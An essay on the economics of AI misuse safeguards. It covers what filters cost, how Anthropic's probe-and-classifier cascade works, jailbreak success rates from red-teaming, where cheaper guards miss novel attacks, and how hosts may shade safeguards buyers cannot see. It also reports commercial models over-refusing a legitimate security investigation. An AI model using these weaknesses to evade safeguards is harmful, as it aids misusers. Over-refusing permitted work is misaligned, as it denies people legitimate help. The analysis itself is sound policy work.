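# When price competition weakens AI misuse safeguards that buyers cannot see

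## Misuse safeguards, the market for model access, and what safeguards cost

A misuse safeguard is anything that a company selling access to an AI model does to stop users from causing harm with it. The company may train the model to refuse dangerous requests, filter what users send and receive, watch accounts for suspicious patterns, or check who its customers are. Filters use computing power and slow down answers, investigators draw salaries, and every safeguard sometimes blocks a harmless request (a false refusal). Together, these burdens are the company's safety overhead.

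Economists would expect price competition to weaken misuse safeguards. Customers can hardly tell a strong safeguard from a weak one, and most would gain little from a strong one because the people defrauded or attacked are usually not the customers themselves. A seller could therefore cut its safeguards and lower its price without losing customers. The temptation to do so depends on how much it would save, which has changed a lot. In early 2025 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reported that a new filter against weapons-related misuse added almost a quarter to the computing cost of running a model. The next version of the filter, a year later, added about one percent.

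### The parties and the price list

A developer is a company that trains a model. Training produces the model's weights, which are billions of numbers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their main models secret and sell access over the internet. DeepSeek, Mistral and others publish theirs, and anyone with enough hardware can run these open-weight models. This has brought hosts into the market, which are companies that run a model someone else trained and charge for access to it. Nagle and Yue (2025) name Groq, Cerebras and Together AI, among others, in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*. A provider is any company that sells access, whether or not it trained the model.

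Many buyers are businesses. A software company, for example, may connect its product to a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another, and the company's customers then become the model's end users. A misuser can open an account with the provider directly or be one of thousands of end users of a legitimate app. The victim normally has no contract with the provider, the software company or the misuser. Harm to people who are neither buyer nor seller is called external harm, and unless the law intervenes, nobody in the chain has to pay for it.

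Providers charge by the token, a fragment of text somewhat shorter than a word. In November 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. According to the Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all charge API customers per token, with no subscription fee or volume discount. Large customers may still pay less than the list price. Zhu (2026) points out in *The Price of Intelligence* that enterprise agreements and committed-use discounts exist and that their terms are mostly private.

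Buyers can easily compare prices per million tokens, especially on marketplaces such as OpenRouter that put many providers behind one interface, but price lists do not show safeguards. Many buyers still choose more expensive models. On OpenRouter, which handles just under 1% of the market, Nagle and Yue found that closed models took 80% of the tokens and over 95% of the revenue, although open models cost about 84% less, weighted by use. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that open models cost 90% less than closed models of the same measured intelligence. Switching costs, brand loyalty and poor information could all explain why customers pay so much more, but Nagle and Yue could not separate their effects.

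### Which safeguards come with the weights

A host that downloads an open-weight model gets some of the developer's safety work for free, mainly refusal training. The developer pays once to train the model on examples of dangerous requests until it tends to decline them. That tendency is stored in the weights, so every host gets it with the model.

However, anyone who holds the weights can change them and weaken or remove these inherited safeguards. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), which models open-weight release, assumes that sophisticated adversaries will strip them out. The safeguards may still deter casual misusers, who lack the skill or patience to remove them. Safeguards that a provider keeps on its own machines are harder to remove, and hosted access also lets the provider monitor use and cut people off.

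| Safeguard | Where it sits | What a host has to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | In the model's weights | Nothing |
| Classifiers (separate, usually smaller models that read requests and answers) | On the provider's machines | Computing for the requests they screen |
| Probes (small detectors that read the model's internal states) | On the provider's machines, attached to one particular model | Almost no computing, but training for each model |
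| Account monitoring | In the provider's logs and with its investigators | Staff and data storage |
| Identity checks | At sign-up, or before access to riskier functions | A cost per customer, and the customers who give up halfway |

So a host that does nothing still sells a model with one safeguard in it. The host chooses and pays for everything below the first row of the table. Hosts differ, so the same open-weight model can come with different filters, speeds and context limits.

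### How fast prices fall

The best-known estimate of how fast AI is getting cheaper comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) looked for the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks, or standard tests of AI performance, in mathematics, science and games. That cost falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on a test of PhD-level science at about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004. The cost falls fastest when a level of performance is new, by 66% a quarter. Two years later the decline has slowed to 32% a quarter, which is still a factor of 4.7 a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can charge a premium while few rivals match its model, and that competition and better technology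 then remove the premium.

Zhu found much smaller price declines. From January 2025 to July 2026, the posted price of any one model fell by about 7% a year. After adjusting for quality, by estimating what a buyer would pay for the same capability across all models on sale, Zhu found a fall of about 40% a year, with a wide margin of error. The average posted price of the models on sale rose slightly over the same period. Zhu could not establish that the quality-adjusted price per completed task fell at all, but the data were too thin to test Epoch's figure.

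These results conflict less than they seem to. Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest seller of a fixed skill, while Zhu follows the whole price list, where new models keep arriving that do more for roughly the same money. The difference matters for safeguards because a developer that keeps releasing better models collects about as much per token as before and can keep paying for its safeguards from that revenue. Companies that sell last year's capability earn less per token. Hosts of open-weight models do much of their business in this older capability, since open models tend to match the best closed ones only after three to six months.

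*Observations About LLM Inference Pricing*, a quick survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), found that hosts of the same model charge substantially different prices. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found a more mixed picture among 29 providers visible to a Chinese routing service in late 2025, 23 of which offered DeepSeek-V3/R1. Most listed prices for popular models were close to the developer's own. But for one model, Qwen3-32B, the researchers calculated that sending each request to a well-chosen host would have cut the bill for about 1.5 million requests by 38%, from 7,355 yuan to 4,577. Several of the researchers work for the company that runs the routing service, and the study did not check whether the cheaper answers were equally good (some hosts quietly serve a cheaper variant than they advertise).

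Even a rough figure of that size is useful because it is larger than the computing cost of any filter discussed below. Hosts can charge less because they have better hardware, better software or spare capacity, so a buyer cannot tell from a low price what state the safeguards are in.

### How a filter went from 24% to 1%

The most detailed cost figures for any safeguard are for a family of classifiers that Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version, in which one classifier checked the user's request and another checked the model's answer. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from a written list of allowed and forbidden content. In a test with 10,000 artificial jailbreaks (attempts to get around the model's safeguards), the classifiers reduced the share that succeeded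 from 86% to 4.4%.

The system used 23.7% more computing and refused an additional 0.38% of harmless queries. The increase in refusals is uncertain because it amounts to 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and Anthropic noted that it was not statistically significant.

For the next version, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives roughly 1% more computing and a refusal rate of 0.05% on harmless queries. The trick is to stop using the expensive classifier on everybody. It works in two steps:

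1. A probe watches every exchange. While a model writes an answer it computes a great many internal values, and it normally throws them away afterwards. The probe takes a weighted sum of these values and turns it into a score for how harmful the exchange looks. Since the model has already done the work, the score is nearly free.
2. If the score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a separate classifier, which reads the request and the answer together. The system combines the two scores and only then decides whether to block.

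*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper on the system, illustrates the difference in computation with an open model. A probe on a model of 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier of 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or some 20,000 times as many. Because a suspicious score triggers a closer check rather than a refusal, the probe can flag exchanges more readily. In a month of real traffic, it sent about 5.5% of exchanges on for that check, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05% for refusal.

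The saving follows from simple arithmetic. If the probe costs nothing, then

overhead ≈ share of exchanges passed on × (cost of the classifier ÷ cost of the model it guards).

Suppose the classifier costs a fifth as much to run as the model. Screening everything adds 20% to the bill, and screening 5.5% of it adds 1.1%. This is only a rough estimate, because the real system also gained from newer classifiers and a faster pipeline, but it is close to the published figures. Cunningham and colleagues put the computing cost of the new system at 3.5% of the old one's. The old system added 23.7%, so the new one adds about 0.8%.

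The formula also shows that the same classifier adds a larger percentage to the cost of running a cheaper model. Anthropic calculated the one percent figure for traffic on Claude Opus 4, a large and expensive model. If a provider used the classifier with a model no bigger than the classifier itself, passing 5.5% of exchanges to it would add 5.5% to the bill, and screening everything would double the bill.

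The saving does not appear to have weakened Anthropic's protection. Outside testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts on the new system, and they found one serious vulnerability. That rate is 0.005 per thousand attempts, compared with 0.019 for the older design. No tester found a single method that worked on all eight test questions. Anthropic ran these tests on its own product, which is a reason for some caution, but the difference between the two rates is large.

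The 87% drop in false refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, deserves a bit more suspicion. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design for comparison, it refused only 0.073% of real traffic, which makes the drop about a third. An intermediate version without the probe did slightly better than the final one, at 0.036%. The probe therefore saves computing, but most of the fall in refusals must have come from something else, such as better training or a different threshold. The difference still matters to a business customer that sends a million harmless requests a month, since the filter blocks 3,800 of them at 0.38% and 500 at 0.05%.

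### What a small host can use

A small host has no Claude model to turn into a classifier, so it will probably download a guard model, which is a classifier that someone else has trained and published, and put it in front of the models it sells access to.

*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compares guards that run on graphics processors, the expensive chips that also run the AI models, with simple statistical classifiers that run on ordinary processors. The graphics-processor guards cost 45 to 80 times as much per request. They also add tens to hundreds of milliseconds of delay, which matters to customers. In the routing service that Li and colleagues studied, 77% of the default settings put speed or throughput ahead of price. A staged system, in which the simple classifier handles the easy cases, cut the cost of screening by up to a factor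 of five.

The simple classifiers work well only on the kinds of attack they have seen before. They classified 72% of unfamiliar attacks as harmless with high confidence, so those attacks never reached the better classifier. Anthropic's cascade and an inferior imitation can look the same from outside and cost about the same to run, even though the imitation lets most new attacks through.

False refusals are the other weak point. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) stacked seven published safeguards, including an 8-billion-parameter guard model, around a small open-weight model. The full stack refused 83% of harmless test prompts. The combined results from testing each safeguard alone had predicted 60%, so the safeguards interfered with one another in ways that a host testing them one by one would have missed.

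Nobody could sell a service that refuses four harmless requests in five, but that figure is not an estimate of the rate for ordinary traffic. The benchmark included harmless prompts written to closely resemble harmful ones, the models tested were old, and most hosts would use fewer than seven layers. Still, Alotaibi and Ahmed tuned each adjustable layer to block 1% of ordinary instructions, which for one layer alone is already twenty times Anthropic's 0.05%. They also found that the setting did not carry over reliably from one collection of harmless prompts to another. Anthropic got its low rate with a classifier it had trained itself and a probe fitted to its own model, whereas a host that offers forty models would have to fit a probe to each. Anthropic could also check its rate on a month of its own traffic.

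### Fixed costs, and why size matters

The costs so far grow with every query, but others are fixed regardless of how many queries the provider answers. The best-documented example is red-teaming, in which people try to break a safeguard before real misusers do. For the first version of Anthropic's classifiers, 183 people attacked a prototype for more than 3,000 hours in total over two months, with up to $15,000 offered for a full break. A later public demonstration involved roughly 3,700 hours of attempts and $55,000 in prizes. Training the classifiers is also a fixed cost. Investigators are partly a fixed cost, since a provider needs a few before it can look into anything, but it needs more as the number of flagged accounts grows. What companies spend on investigators and identity checks does not seem to be public.

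An invented example shows how a price drop affects the two kinds of cost. A large provider sells 1,000 trillion tokens a year and a small host sells 5 trillion. Both charge $2.60 per million tokens and spend half of that on computing. Each also wants a basic safety programme costing $2 million a year, which covers eight specialists at $200,000 each and $400,000 for red-teaming and classifier training. The price then falls 13-fold, to $0.20, computing costs fall in proportion, and the number of tokens sold stays the same.

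| Cost as a share of revenue | Large, at $2.60 | Large, at $0.20 | Small, at $2.60 | Small, at $0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $2.6 billion | $200 million | $13 million | $1 million |
| Safety programme ($2 million) | 0.08% | 1% | 15% | 200% |
| Classifier adding 1% to computing | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Classifier adding 23.7% to computing | 12% | 12% | 12% | 12% |

As a share of revenue, the per-query overhead does not depend on the provider's size. It also does not grow as prices fall, because the classifier runs on the same computing as the model, and that computing keeps getting cheaper. For the large provider, the cost of the fixed programme is negligible at the old price and still affordable at the new one. For the small host, it is a serious expense at the old price and twice its revenue at the new one.

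Keeping the number of tokens constant is the harshest assumption here. People use more AI as it gets cheaper, and if the number of tokens sold also grew 13-fold, revenue and all the shares in the table would not change. A fall in price therefore hurts the fixed part of the safety budget only to the extent that volume doesn't grow enough to offset it. Volume may well grow enough across the whole market, but it is much riskier to assume this for one host among two dozen selling the same model.

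Prices can also fall because competition shrinks margins while computing costs stay the same. Suppose the price settles at $0.11 per million tokens and computing costs $0.10, leaving a margin of one cent. A classifier that adds 1% to computing costs takes a tenth of that margin. One that adds 23.7% costs more than two cents, so no provider of any size could run it without raising prices. Before other expenses, the large provider earns $10 million a year and can still pay for the $2 million safety programme, but the small host earns only $50,000 and cannot.

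The 2026 classifier matters for competition because a provider under price pressure has a strong reason to drop a filter with 24% overhead, but little to gain by dropping one with 1%. However, achieving that saving took research, red-teaming and custom training, which turned a per-query cost partly into a fixed cost that small hosts cannot afford. They could share the expense by renting screening from a specialist, or they could rely only on the refusal training that came with the weights, which is free.

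### An overhead that buyers notice

Customers notice when a safeguard blocks legitimate work, though they may not notice when one is missing. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, the company whose website most open-weight developers use to publish their models. The security team wanted to use AI models to reconstruct the intruder's actions from a log of more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The log was full of real attack commands, and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

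The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and finished in hours work that would usually take days. The team saw a further advantage in keeping sensitive data in-house. At that point Hugging Face did not know which model had driven the attack. OpenAI revealed on July 21 that its own models had been involved (Fortune, 2026).

This is one company's account, and it doesn't name the providers or count the refusals, but it shows that average refusal rates can hide how often particular users are refused. Anthropic's 0.05% figure is an average over all traffic, for a filter that covers only weapons of mass destruction. A team investigating a break-in sends almost nothing but attack material, so a filter against hacking can block nearly all of its work while barely changing the provider's overall refusal rate. False refusals fall mostly on a few professions, and people in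 those professions know exactly which work is being refused.

The commercial providers lost business immediately, since a paying customer took the job elsewhere. The loss may also last, because Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own infrastructure before an incident. It added that this was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and that it was sharing its experience with the providers.

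A provider that gets such a complaint can loosen the filter for everyone, which costs nothing and pleases the customer at once. It could instead vet security teams and exempt them, which keeps the filter in place for other users. But vetting requires identity checks and people to run them, which adds to the fixed costs that a small provider is least able to pay.

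## Credence quality: safeguards that are hidden, and safeguards that buyers do not value

Hardly any customers would notice if a provider dismissed half the people who investigate suspicious accounts. Economists classify qualities by when buyers can judge them. Phillip Nelson began this classification in 1970 by distinguishing search goods, such as clothes, which buyers can inspect before paying, from experience goods, such as wine, which they have to consume to judge. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality buyers may be unable to judge even after consuming them.

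Most products mix all three, so it is easier to sort attributes than whole goods, as *The Economics of Consumer Information Acquisition* (1980) proposed. For access to an AI model, the price per token is a search quality because buyers can see it on the price list. The clarity and speed of the answers are experience qualities because buyers can judge them after a week's use. The work of the provider's investigators is a credence quality because the product runs the same with or without them.

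### The mechanic's problem

The standard theory of credence goods is about experts who tell customers what they need and then sell it to them. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) distinguishes three ways to cheat, and *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) illustrates them with a broken cooler in a car. A mechanic undertreats the customer by replacing only the gasket when the car needs a new cooler, overtreats by replacing the cooler when a new gasket would have been enough, and overcharges by fitting a gasket but billing for a cooler.

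Prices alone can sometimes keep the mechanic honest. Suppose, with invented figures, that a gasket job costs the mechanic $50 and a new cooler $400. At prices of $150 and $500, the mechanic earns $100 either way and has no reason to lie. This works if customers can check which part they got, which is why people ask for the old part back. Prices can also keep the mechanic honest without this check if the mechanic is liable for repairs that fail. The two jobs then tend toward a single price, and the mechanic gains nothing by doing unnecessary work. Dulleck and Kerschbamer's result also requires that customers are alike and stay with whoever made the diagnosis.

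If customers can neither check the repair nor punish the mechanic, the mechanic can fit the gasket every time, bill for the cooler and earn $450. Customers expect this. Sheldon (2016), in *Certification Mechanisms for Credence Attributes of Foods*, says that every seller then charges one price and provides the cheap treatment, and if this treatment is worth too little to customers, the market disappears.

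### Where misuse safeguards fit

Buyers of model access are close to that last case, but much of the mechanic example does not apply to them. A provider does not diagnose its customers and then decide how much filtering they need. *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) calls the bundling of diagnosis and service crucial to the original problem. Without a diagnosis, second opinions and the separation of doctors from pharmacies are of no use. Overtreatment is not a problem either, because excess filtering adds computing costs and annoys customers with false refusals. Undertreatment does have a counterpart in filters that are too weak, and overcharging has one in premiums for safeguards that the provider advertises but does not run.

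A smaller branch of the literature fits better. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, say it deals with qualities that are "expensive to judge even after purchase". Their examples are organic food, tuna caught without harming dolphins, and low-emission electricity. Buyers know what they want but cannot tell whether they got it, because low-emission electricity, for example, lights a lamp exactly as any other electricity does.

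In most of these examples, as with misuse safeguards, the damage falls on someone other than the buyer. A driver usually discovers a botched repair when the car leaks again, and complains to the mechanic. When a provider's filter fails, the misuser gets what they wanted and other customers notice nothing. Someone who has lost money to a fraudulent message can seldom tell which model wrote it. So a provider lacks even the late and incomplete feedback that pushes a mechanic to do careful work.

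### What a buyer can find out by testing

Anyone can learn something about a model's safeguards by opening an account and making a dangerous request, which is a reason to doubt that safeguards are credence qualities. A few minutes of testing will show that a model has no refusal training, and trying some well-known jailbreaks may show that there is no working classifier. False refusals are even easier to find, because the buyer only has to send ordinary work.

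A buyer can prove that a safeguard is weak by breaking it, but learns very little from a failed attack. Suppose one filter lets through one attack in 10,000 and another lets through one in 100,000. If a buyer makes 1,000 attempts on each, there is a 90% chance that every attempt on the first filter fails and a 99% chance that every attempt on the second does. To be 95% confident that a filter lets through fewer than one attack in 10,000, the buyer would need about 30,000 failed attempts in a row. Real attackers also do better than this calculation assumes, because they learn from their failures.

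The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, notes that red-teaming results depend on who takes part, how many rounds of attack they get and which tools the model can use. It warns that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low. A cheap filter that stops only familiar attacks may do well in a buyer's test. Counting refusals automatically is also hard. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports that open-source tools for detecting refusals perform significantly worse than proprietary models.

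Some safeguards do not show in the model's answers. Account monitoring looks for patterns over weeks or across many accounts, so a few test questions may not trigger it. If the tester's account stays open, the provider may not be monitoring it, or an investigator may have looked and recognised a test. A buyer can see that a provider asks for identity documents but not whether a forged one would pass. Bengio and colleagues list customer vetting, account closures and continuous monitoring among the ways of reducing risk, and testing the model's answers reveals almost nothing about any of them. Even a thorough test shows only how the safeguards worked on the day the buyer ran it, because a provider can change a filter's threshold overnight.

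Outside testing makes safeguards somewhat less hidden, but it remains expensive, and that is enough to make them a credence quality under the second definition. A single customer with a modest bill has little reason to pay for its own tests, though published safety tests can spread the expense over many buyers.

Fraudsters can discover that a safeguard is weak more easily than honest buyers can, because they need to find only one way past it. They may therefore know about and exploit a weakness that buyers who would prefer a stronger safeguard cannot see.

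### Buyers who cannot see, and buyers who would not pay

Buyers' present behaviour cannot show whether they would pay for strong safeguards if someone solved the measurement problem. *Happy Shoes IV* (Slee, 2007), a blog post on ethical consumption, argues that when shoppers cannot verify how companies make their products, the outcome is the same as if shoppers did not care. A market could therefore have weak safeguards whether or not its customers would pay for better ones.

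A formula from Zhang, Li and Bao (2026), in *AI as a Credence Good*, helps to separate the two. They study the reliability of AI answers, which users often cannot judge but do benefit from. In their model, a more reliable product is slower, and its average perceived advantage, before price, is

λ × v − ℓ,

where λ is the share of users who can make sense of a certificate of reliability, v is what reliability is worth to a user, and ℓ is the nuisance of waiting longer. Say that v is $10 and ℓ is $1. If 5% of users understand the certificate, the advantage is minus 50 cents and the worse product looks better. If everyone understands it, the advantage is $9.

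If we replace reliability with a filter against weapons help that is worth nothing to the user, v is zero. The advantage is then minus $1 no matter how many buyers understand the certificate, so better information does not create demand for the filter.

Two experiments suggest that information about quality helps when users bear the loss themselves. In *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), participants chose whether to rely on AI systems of uncertain quality, and even partial disclosure steered them away from low-quality ones. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), participants bid for a label guaranteeing that their data would not leak. The average bid was close to the theoretical optimum, and people who chose to use the AI service bid more than theory predicted. Real labels can rarely guarantee so much, so the bids are probably higher than people would pay for a real label.

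A misuse safeguard has slight value to customers, since they can be defrauded too, but even a customer who fears fraud has little reason to pay for it. Imagine a provider with a million customers and a safeguard that costs $1 million a year. The safeguard prevents $10 million of fraud, ten times its cost, but that benefit is spread evenly over a population of 100 million. Each customer would pay $1 to avoid an expected loss of 10 cents. A customer who moved to a cheaper provider would also keep nearly all of that benefit, as long as the others stayed.

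Proposals for fixing the market often treat the two problems as one. Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, want companies to publish standardised information about their AI systems so that insurers, auditors, investors and large buyers can reward the safer ones. They describe the failure to measure private risks and the failure to price harm to others as a single market failure. But their formula for the value of an AI investment starts from the private expected return, which they acknowledge leaves out harm to others unless someone adds it. Disclosure can correct a company's estimate of its own risk without giving it a reason to care about risks to other people. They do not claim that market forces alone can protect society.

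Bengio and colleagues treat what developers withhold from outsiders as a separate problem from harm to third parties. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts severe misuse among the external harms of AI and concludes that a more efficient market would have to put a price on these harms.

### Four buyers with a perfect gauge

Suppose that every provider had to display a perfectly accurate score, from 0 to 100, for its misuse safeguards, covering everything from refusal training to misuse investigations. One provider scores 90 and another 30. Their models are otherwise identical, but the safer one costs 1% more.

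A law firm would probably choose a provider on grounds other than the gauge. Its lawyers are not going to build weapons, and the gauge doesn't measure what the firm cares about, which is whether the provider keeps files confidential and avoids inventing court cases. Its criminal defence team might even prefer the provider that scores 30, because the team often asks about drugs and violence and would get fewer false refusals. A partner who feared an embarrassing news story might still pay the extra 1%.

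The maker of a children's app would be very interested in the gauge, but would want to know what it covers. It would gladly pay for filters against sexual content and encouragement of self-harm, because the children are its own users and their parents can leave. The filter against nerve agents has little commercial value to it. But false refusals also do it little harm, so it may well buy the whole package and help pay for safeguards that protect strangers. Or it could buy from the cheaper provider and add its own filter.

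A security researcher who studies real attacks would choose the provider with the low safety score, unless the safer provider offered an exemption for vetted professionals. Hugging Face's team made much the same choice after its break-in.

The fraudster would also choose the provider that scores 30, and would consult the gauge more often than anyone else. A public ranking of safeguards would show fraudsters which providers have the weakest ones.

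With perfect information, the careful provider would gain the children's app and perhaps the nervous law firm, while its rival would gain the researcher and the fraudster. The mix would vary by market, but strong safeguards would not necessarily pay for themselves. The gauge would be far more useful to a regulator or a court, which can hold a provider accountable for a low reading.

The same two distinctions sort five qualities that people often lump together as "AI safety":

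| | Buyers can judge it fairly well | Buyers can hardly judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers would pay for it | Factual accuracy; protection of the product's own users | Data confidentiality; resistance to injected instructions |
| Most buyers would pay little or nothing | None of the five | Blocking of weapons help |

Injected instructions are commands that an attacker hides in text such as a web page or an email, and a model that reads them may obey as if its user had given them. Buyers want protection because their own data and accounts are at stake, but they may not notice a weakness until an attack succeeds. Factual accuracy could go in either column. A programmer finds out quickly when code does not run, but Zhang and colleagues note that some code fails only in rare cases and that bad legal or medical advice can persuade a layperson. Protection of the product's own users is in the left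 column because a company can test its own app and hears complaints when something goes wrong.

A perfect measure would let buyers see whether a model blocks help with weapons. That would move this safeguard one column to the left in the table, but it would stay in the bottom row. It would move up only if buyers or providers had to bear part of the harm, or if buyers cared about the victims. The table also gives reason for caution about surveys that find companies will pay more for "safe" AI, because the companies may be thinking only of the safeguards in the top row.

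Refusals, unlike any of the five, belong in the bottom left cell, because they are the part of a misuse safeguard that ordinary users see, and users dislike them. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) found that flat refusals consistently drew the most negative reactions and partial answers the least negative. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), adding a short explanation to infrequent refusals raised average satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. Satisfaction across all answers was still slightly lower than among people who met no refusals (3.21 against 3.38), though the difference was barely statistically significant. Refusals therefore make a product worse for users with harmless requests, but good wording keeps the loss small.

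### Buyers who pay for other people's sake

Some people do pay to protect strangers. Shoppers buy fair-trade coffee and dolphin-friendly tuna although they taste no different from the ordinary kinds. *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* describes laboratory markets in which sellers could offer a cheap product that harmed a third party or a more expensive one that did not. About 45% of the products traded were the harmless kind, whereas only the cheap product would have sold if everyone were selfish. Buyers paid more for the harmless product, but not enough to cover its full extra cost, so sellers gave up some profit as well.

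The buyers in that experiment could see which product was which. When buyers cannot, someone else may be able to check for them. Feddersen and Gilligan (2001), in *Saints and Markets*, model a market with two firms whose practices consumers care about but cannot observe, even after purchase. An activist inspects one of the firms at random and tells the public what it found. This can be enough to keep at least one firm behaving well. Both firms may do so, or one may serve the conscientious customers and the other everyone else, depending on how easily consumers can substitute one product for the other. The model shows that a credence quality can survive if buyers care about it and trust an inspector, though the outcome may not be the best for society.

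For AI models, groups that publish safety tests come closest to this role. But an inspector who sees only a model's answers will miss the same things as any other outside tester. To judge how well a provider monitors accounts, the inspector would need access to the provider's records.

Misuse safeguards have a further disadvantage compared with dolphin-friendly tuna. If half of all shoppers switch to that tuna, fishing fleets have less reason to use nets that kill dolphins, so fewer die. But fraudsters can still open accounts with careless AI providers even if half of all customers switch to careful ones. The provider with the weakest safeguards therefore determines how well everyone is protected, which economists call a weakest-link problem. Conscientious buyers get less for their money than they do when they buy tuna, and those who realise this have less reason to keep paying.

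Their money achieves more when the careful provider's model can do something dangerous that no other model can, because a misuser who is turned away then has no equally good alternative. That advantage lasts only until a less careful provider offers the same capability, which usually happens within months with open-weight models.

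## Quality shading: saving on what buyers do not notice

Quality shading means saving money by lowering quality in ways buyers do not notice. A hotel shades quality when it washes its blankets once a month instead of once a week and charges the same for the room. An AI model provider could do it by screening half as many requests, or by not replacing an investigator who leaves.

Shading is easy to confuse with adverse selection, which George Akerlof described in "The Market for 'Lemons'" (1970). Owners of used cars know whether their cars are good, but buyers do not. Suppose half the cars are worth $10,000 and half are worth $4,000. Buyers will pay about $7,000 for a car of unknown quality. If owners of good cars want at least $8,000, they will keep them, and soon only bad cars will be for sale. Average quality falls because the good cars leave the market, without anyone making a car worse.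 In the market for model access, adverse selection would drive out careful providers, whereas shading would leave the same providers in business with weaker safeguards.

Fraud requires deception. A host that advertises a filter on every request but runs it on one in ten is lying to its customers, whereas a host that never mentioned filters can switch one off without lying to anyone. Serving a cheap model under the name of an expensive one is much closer to fraud, because the host has promised customers the model named on the bill.

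A company can also sell a plainer product openly. An old OpenRouter listing for an Anthropic model, *Claude v2.0 (self-moderated)*, offered a "faster endpoint" where Anthropic, not OpenRouter, moderated the answers. Customers could read about the difference and choose.

### Why effort moves to what buyers measure

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Holmstrom and Milgrom study workers who have several tasks, only some of which can be measured. One example is paying teachers based on their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

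A simple version of the model shows why. An employee splits their attention between a task that the employer can measure, t₁, and one that nobody can measure, t₂. Pay is a fixed wage β plus a bonus α for each unit of measured work, and the strain of working, C, depends only on total effort. Leaving out luck, the employee ends up with

β + α × t₁ − C(t₁ + t₂).

An employee who moves an hour from the unmeasured task to the measured one earns another α in bonus, and the job is no more tiring. Any bonus therefore leads the employee to neglect the unmeasured task entirely. A fixed wage gives the employee no reason to neglect either task, so Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that it can be the best contract even when the employer has good measures of some of the work.

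Customers reward providers for low prices, speed and benchmark scores, much as the employer in the model pays a bonus. Li and colleagues studied hosts through a Chinese routing service and proposed a formula for how a router should choose a host for each request. The formula includes cost, delay, speed and the risks of timeouts, malformed output, truncated input, billing problems and getting the wrong model. It leaves out misuse safeguards, which make no difference to the customer who sent the request. Hosts seem to work on what routers measure. For several models, responses started after a shorter delay in the last week of the study than in the model's first week on the service. Li and colleagues have no data on whether safeguards weakened over the same period.

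An employer can scrap a bonus that leads staff to neglect other work, but nobody can scrap the rewards in a market, because thousands of customers set them. A developer can still follow another of Holmstrom and Milgrom's recommendations and give measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. Misuse investigators who aren't judged on speed or sales have no reason to neglect their work to improve either. Someone still has to set their budget, though. And at a host with ten employees, the engineer who maintains the filter is probably also the one who makes the model faster.

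### The argument in four premises

The argument that providers will shade misuse safeguards needs four premises:

1. Safeguards cost money.
2. Buyers do not notice when a provider cuts them.
3. The saving raises the provider's profit or sales.
4. No other penalty follows.

If all four premises hold, a provider that cares only about profit will cut its safeguards. Whether it faces some other penalty depends mainly on how much trust it would lose after a scandal and whether courts would make it pay. The other three premises each have a weak point.

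Some safeguards, such as refusal training and Anthropic's newer classifier, cost so little that dropping them saves almost nothing. A small provider saves much more by going without investigators and identity checks. If providers shade quality, they will therefore probably start by cutting staff, whose work outsiders can hardly see.

Tests from outside often miss quality cuts, though buyers may get better at spotting them. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) set up model substitutions and tried to detect them from outside. They trained text classifiers to tell four models from their quantized versions, which store the weights at lower precision and so run more cheaply. With 10,000 training answers from each version, the classifiers were right about half the time, no better than chance. Benchmarks barely helped. Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on a broad knowledge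 test, and its quantized version scored 77.8%. A statistical comparison of many answers worked better for large models, but it did no better than chance when the cheaper version answered only a fifth of the requests.

Detection has since become better and very cheap. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, measures how surprising each answer would be if it came from the advertised model. It allows for legitimate differences in configuration and counts the answers that are still unusually surprising. An audit of 200 requests costs less than 16 cents in API charges and takes a few minutes on a graphics processor. In simulated audits where a substitute model wrote 10% of the answers, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It was also tested on 26 endpoints (each one host's version of one model) that served the advertised model, and its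 false-alarm rate stayed below 7% for each.

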